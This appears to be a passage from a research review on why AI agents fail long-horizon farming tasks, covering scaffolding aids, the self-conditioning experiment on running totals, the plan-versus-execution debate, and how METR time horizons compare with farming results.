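- Simplify the actions. One command waters the field, so the agent can't miss.
- Supply a memory. The scaffold keeps a correct record of past actions and shows it at every step.
- Restore the correct state after an error. The researcher waters the missed plant, or corrects the agent's record, and lets the run continue. This shows whether one early slip ruined the run or the agent keeps making new ones.

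Adding one aid at a time can hide its effect when an agent has several weaknesses. Suppose growing the crop requires planning, seeing, acting and remembering, and an agent has an independent 30% chance of managing each. It succeeds 0.8% of the time. Perfect memory raises that to 2.7%, but the agent is still more likely than not to fail 21 attempts in a row, so a researcher might conclude that memory doesn't matter. It works better to supply all four aids and then remove one. The agent's success rate would then drop from 100% to 30%, which a handful of runs would reveal.

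The aids also overlap in what they help with. A text that gives the days left until harvest shows the agent the state of the field, but it also means the agent doesn't have to remember when it sowed. A command that waters every dry plant also finds the plants.

### What each test supplied

| Test | Plan | State | Simple actions | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cradle | Nearly all of it | No, screenshots only | For the house, the bed and the shop, but not for watering | A summary that the model wrote |
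| StarDojo | No | Text for the nearest tiles, plus a screenshot | Only for walking to a nearby tile | One previous step |
| Orak | No, but all prices and growing times | Yes, in text | Yes | Yes |
| Vending-Bench | No | In text, partly on request | Yes | Recent history, plus notes the agent had to look up |
| Minecraft, GPT-6 Astra | Unclear | Apparently only the screen | Apparently not | Unclear |
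| Minecraft, Gemini 4 Argon team | No | Yes, in text | Basic actions and route-finding | Private and shared notes |
| Crop simulators | No | Yes, as measurements | Yes | In the wheat test, advice based on earlier results |

None of these tests restored the correct state after an error.

Orak comes closest to testing planning alone, because its agents had help with almost everything else. Their main mistake, buying less profitable seeds, was one of planning. StarDojo gave its agents much less help and attributes only 21% of one agent's errors to long-term planning.

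Any two rows of the table differ in several columns, so comparing scores between tests can't isolate a cause. Comparisons within one test are safer. For example, GPT-4o scored 81 on Orak's farm when it had the text and zero when it had only a screenshot, with the same rules and commands, so the zero doesn't show that it couldn't plan.

### Adding numbers with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues remove planning from the task in their experiment. They define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying those steps out. They argue that when a model fails a long, simple task, researchers often blame poor reasoning, although the model may be able to identify the right steps but make mistakes carrying them out.

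The task is to keep a running total. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter English words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the total and replies with the new total. If "river" is 12 and "table" is −40, the correct replies are 12 and then −28. The model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), so it only has to execute.

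Sinha and colleagues first tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

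Accuracy fell as the task went on. The researchers scored each turn on whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This rule doesn't count an old mistake again, so the falling scores mean that the models made new mistakes more often.

### How past errors cause new ones

The decline had two likely causes. The models might cope badly with longer text of any kind, or the errors in that text might lead them to make more. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Any decline that remained when the history had no errors must come from length.

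Both explanations were right. The smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a perfect history, and worse still as the share of errors in the history rose. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text with the most likely words will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

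Telling the models to recheck their totals at every turn didn't solve the problem. It helped the Gemma models at first, but their accuracy collapsed once the checks had filled the context window. Showing the models only their most recent turns worked better. This suits a running total, because the last total contains everything the model needs. It would suit an agent on a farm only if the agent's latest note recorded what it had planted, where, and how often it had watered.

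Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, didn't show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. The researchers suggest that training these models to succeed at the task may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. Another possible reason they give is that the scaffold deletes the models' working after each turn, so they start each turn afresh. When an ordinary model was asked to write out its working, its accuracy still fell as the errors increased.

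Reasoning also let models do far more in one reply. When Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and asked for the final total, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without reasoning. The table gives the longest list that each reasoning model totalled correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Numbers added in one reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
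| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

These models all date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with their successors.

### What the adding task can explain about farming

The experiment shows that a model can fail a long task even when it is given a perfect plan. It doesn't show how often this happens on a farm, where actions can miss their target and the agent has to find out the state of the field. Sinha and colleagues describe success at their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

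The results count against the idea that the stronger models fail at farming because they can't follow a long list of steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro could carry out 120 steps of a supplied plan in one reply, but it failed all three attempts at StarDojo's garlic task, which needs four waterings. Difficulty with seeing the field, moving around it or remembering what happened the day before is a better explanation.

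Self-conditioning fits the long collapses in Vending-Bench more closely, because those agents kept rereading their own false statements. But o3-mini collapsed too, even though it is a reasoning model. Reasoning may protect a model from wrong sums in its history without protecting it from a wrong belief about its situation.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They counted runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, and estimate that something similar occurred in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, 33% in an online shopping test and 20% in a test of general assistants. The true shares may be much lower, because an agent can also repeat a mistake when it fails to find a better action.

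### Diagnoses from 2026

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* starts with tasks that agents can usually do and makes them longer. The researchers measure length by the fewest actions that a perfect agent would need, so wasted actions don't make a task count as longer. They either insert extra steps into a task or join several tasks. In a farming game, asking for a cauliflower instead of a parsnip would insert steps, while asking for a parsnip and three units of milk would join two tasks.

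GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, attempted each set of tasks three times, working with websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. As the tasks got longer, success generally held up or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on websites and later with operating systems and databases. Even a small extension made the robot tasks much harder, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine when an agent's success drops.

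A language model then read the records of failed runs and assigned causes from seven categories. Environment errors, misread instructions, faulty planning and the build-up of earlier mistakes made up 72.5% of failures. The other 27.5% were lost information, forgotten instructions and false assumptions, so at most about a quarter of failures were due to memory. These figures can't establish the paper's conclusion that planning and memory failures increasingly dominate as tasks get longer, because the main text breaks down the causes by task type, not by length.

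Their category for forgetting is useful for the farm because they distinguish information that has dropped out of the model's context from an instruction that is still there but the model no longer follows. A longer memory would help only with lost information. An agent that skips a watering while the instruction to water daily is still in its prompt needs a different fix, such as a reminder or a check before bedtime.

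The labels are less certain than the percentages suggest. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failed runs had an agreement score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The language model agreed more closely with one human annotator, at 0.84, but this mainly shows that it had learned to label runs as that person did. Some categories also overlap. One example of an environment error, in which a command fails and the agent carries on as if it had worked, is almost the same as an example of accumulated error. StarDojo's fertiliser run would fit either category.

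*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) changes how the agent carries out its plan and measures the effect, instead of labelling failures afterwards. The model declares which of four kinds of plan it will follow (predefined, sequential, hierarchical or search), and software built for that kind of plan carries it out. The comparison agent makes a plan and then chooses its actions one at a time. The matching software raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, but only from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix.

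Holding the agent to its plan therefore removed more than four-fifths of the failures in the household tasks and about an eighth of those in the software tasks. This is probably because household tasks follow a few familiar patterns, while someone fixing a bug often can't know the right steps until they have found the cause. Growing a parsnip is more like a household task, so software that enforced the daily routine might help a great deal. It would help less on Orak's farm, where most models lost money by choosing the wrong seeds.

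A plan can also fail because the planner hasn't seen enough. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) studies agents that search for a coin in a text game without knowing how the rooms connect. "Aggressive" planners, which commit to a route based on guesses about what they haven't seen, reached a different room from the one they had planned in 809 of 3,953 rounds of planning. For "conservative" planners, this happened in 100 of 2,693 stretches of a plan. It is hard to say whether such a wrong turn is an error of planning or of seeing, since the agent was guessing at connections it couldn't see.

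In 805 of the 809 rounds, the game soon exposed the wrong guess by rejecting a later action in the same plan. Stardew Valley would reveal a wrong guess about a door just as quickly, but it doesn't reject any action when an agent wrongly assumes it has already watered the garlic.

### Whether keeping to a plan is part of planning

Some researchers would object to separating planning from execution in this way. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* counts carrying out a plan faithfully as part of successful planning, along with choosing a suitable one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, treats planning, memory and execution as separate stages but argues that none of them alone determines whether a long task succeeds.

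There is a good argument for the broader definition of planning. A farming agent can't settle everything on day 1, because each morning it has to decide again that watering matters more than its other options. If it goes mining on day 3 and the crop dries out, it had a good schedule but gave it too little weight, and most people would call that bad planning. GPT-6 Astra's hours of potato farming could be a failure of this kind, since it could move and use its tools well enough to farm but no longer pursued the dragon.

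A good planner also allows for its own mistakes. An agent that misses 5% of waterings and sows its cauliflower on the 16th, with no spare days, has made a poor plan, even if the schedule would work for an agent that never missed one. It should sow earlier, check the soil before bed or build a sprinkler. On this view, a missed watering can reveal a planning error made two weeks before.

The narrower definition is more useful for finding a remedy. If the agent succeeds once it has a written count of its waterings, its developers should improve its notes, whatever they call the failure. The broad definition would give the same label to an agent that can't work out a schedule and one that works it out but then misreads a tile, even though better notes or vision wouldn't help the first.

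A simple test could distinguish some of these cases. Researchers could copy a run on the morning of day 3 and ask the agent in the copy what it has planted, whether the plant needs water and what it intends to do. The original run would continue without these questions, because they could remind the agent to water. If the agent answers correctly in the copy but goes mining in the original, it has dropped the plan even though it could still state it. If it can't say that it planted anything, its memory has failed.

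### METR's 27-hour time horizon

The farming results look strange beside AI models' progress on software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest measurements, in which public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in early 2025. A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily look after a plant for five days, and a model that can't grow garlic may still be able to do 27 hours of work.

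METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these hours of human work don't measure how long an agent can keep working on its own. METR also doesn't count many small jobs as one long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because different people could solve them at the same time. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem and the agent needs to know what it has already tried.

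Watering a crop falls between these two. Nobody can do Thursday's watering on Monday, so the work can't be shared out in the same way. But on Thursday the agent needs almost nothing it learned on Monday except where the plant is. A long farming routine therefore tests whether the agent keeps returning to an easy job, unlike a long software task, which tests whether it can build on a growing body of its own work.

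The two kinds of test also require different levels of reliability. METR's horizon is based on a 50% success rate. If the failure rate were constant, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99.8% of the time at the five minutes of work a parsnip takes, but the real relationship is less regular. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. So a task that takes a human very little time isn't necessarily easy. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success, which would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

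The lengths of long tasks are also uncertain. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January included 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them. It has since added harder tasks.

The agent's access to its surroundings matters too. In a software task, it can read files as text, act by typing commands and often run a test to see whether a change worked, so in the terms of the table above, it has the state and fairly simple actions. An agent that plays from screenshots has neither, and METR's figure doesn't measure how well it would find a wet tile. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Even within AI research, progress is uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an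 MIT Technology Review article, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

Part of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing models of different ages. The StarDojo and Orak scores are mostly for models from 2024 and 2025, while the 27-hour figure is for models from late 2026. But the two measures ranked even older models differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon when METR first published its results in March 2025, yet the older GPT-4o beat it by 27 points on Orak's farm, though with a scaffold that suited GPT-4o.

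A high farming score would be equally poor evidence of skill at software, because a short script that couldn't fix any bugs could carry out Orak's parsnip plan.
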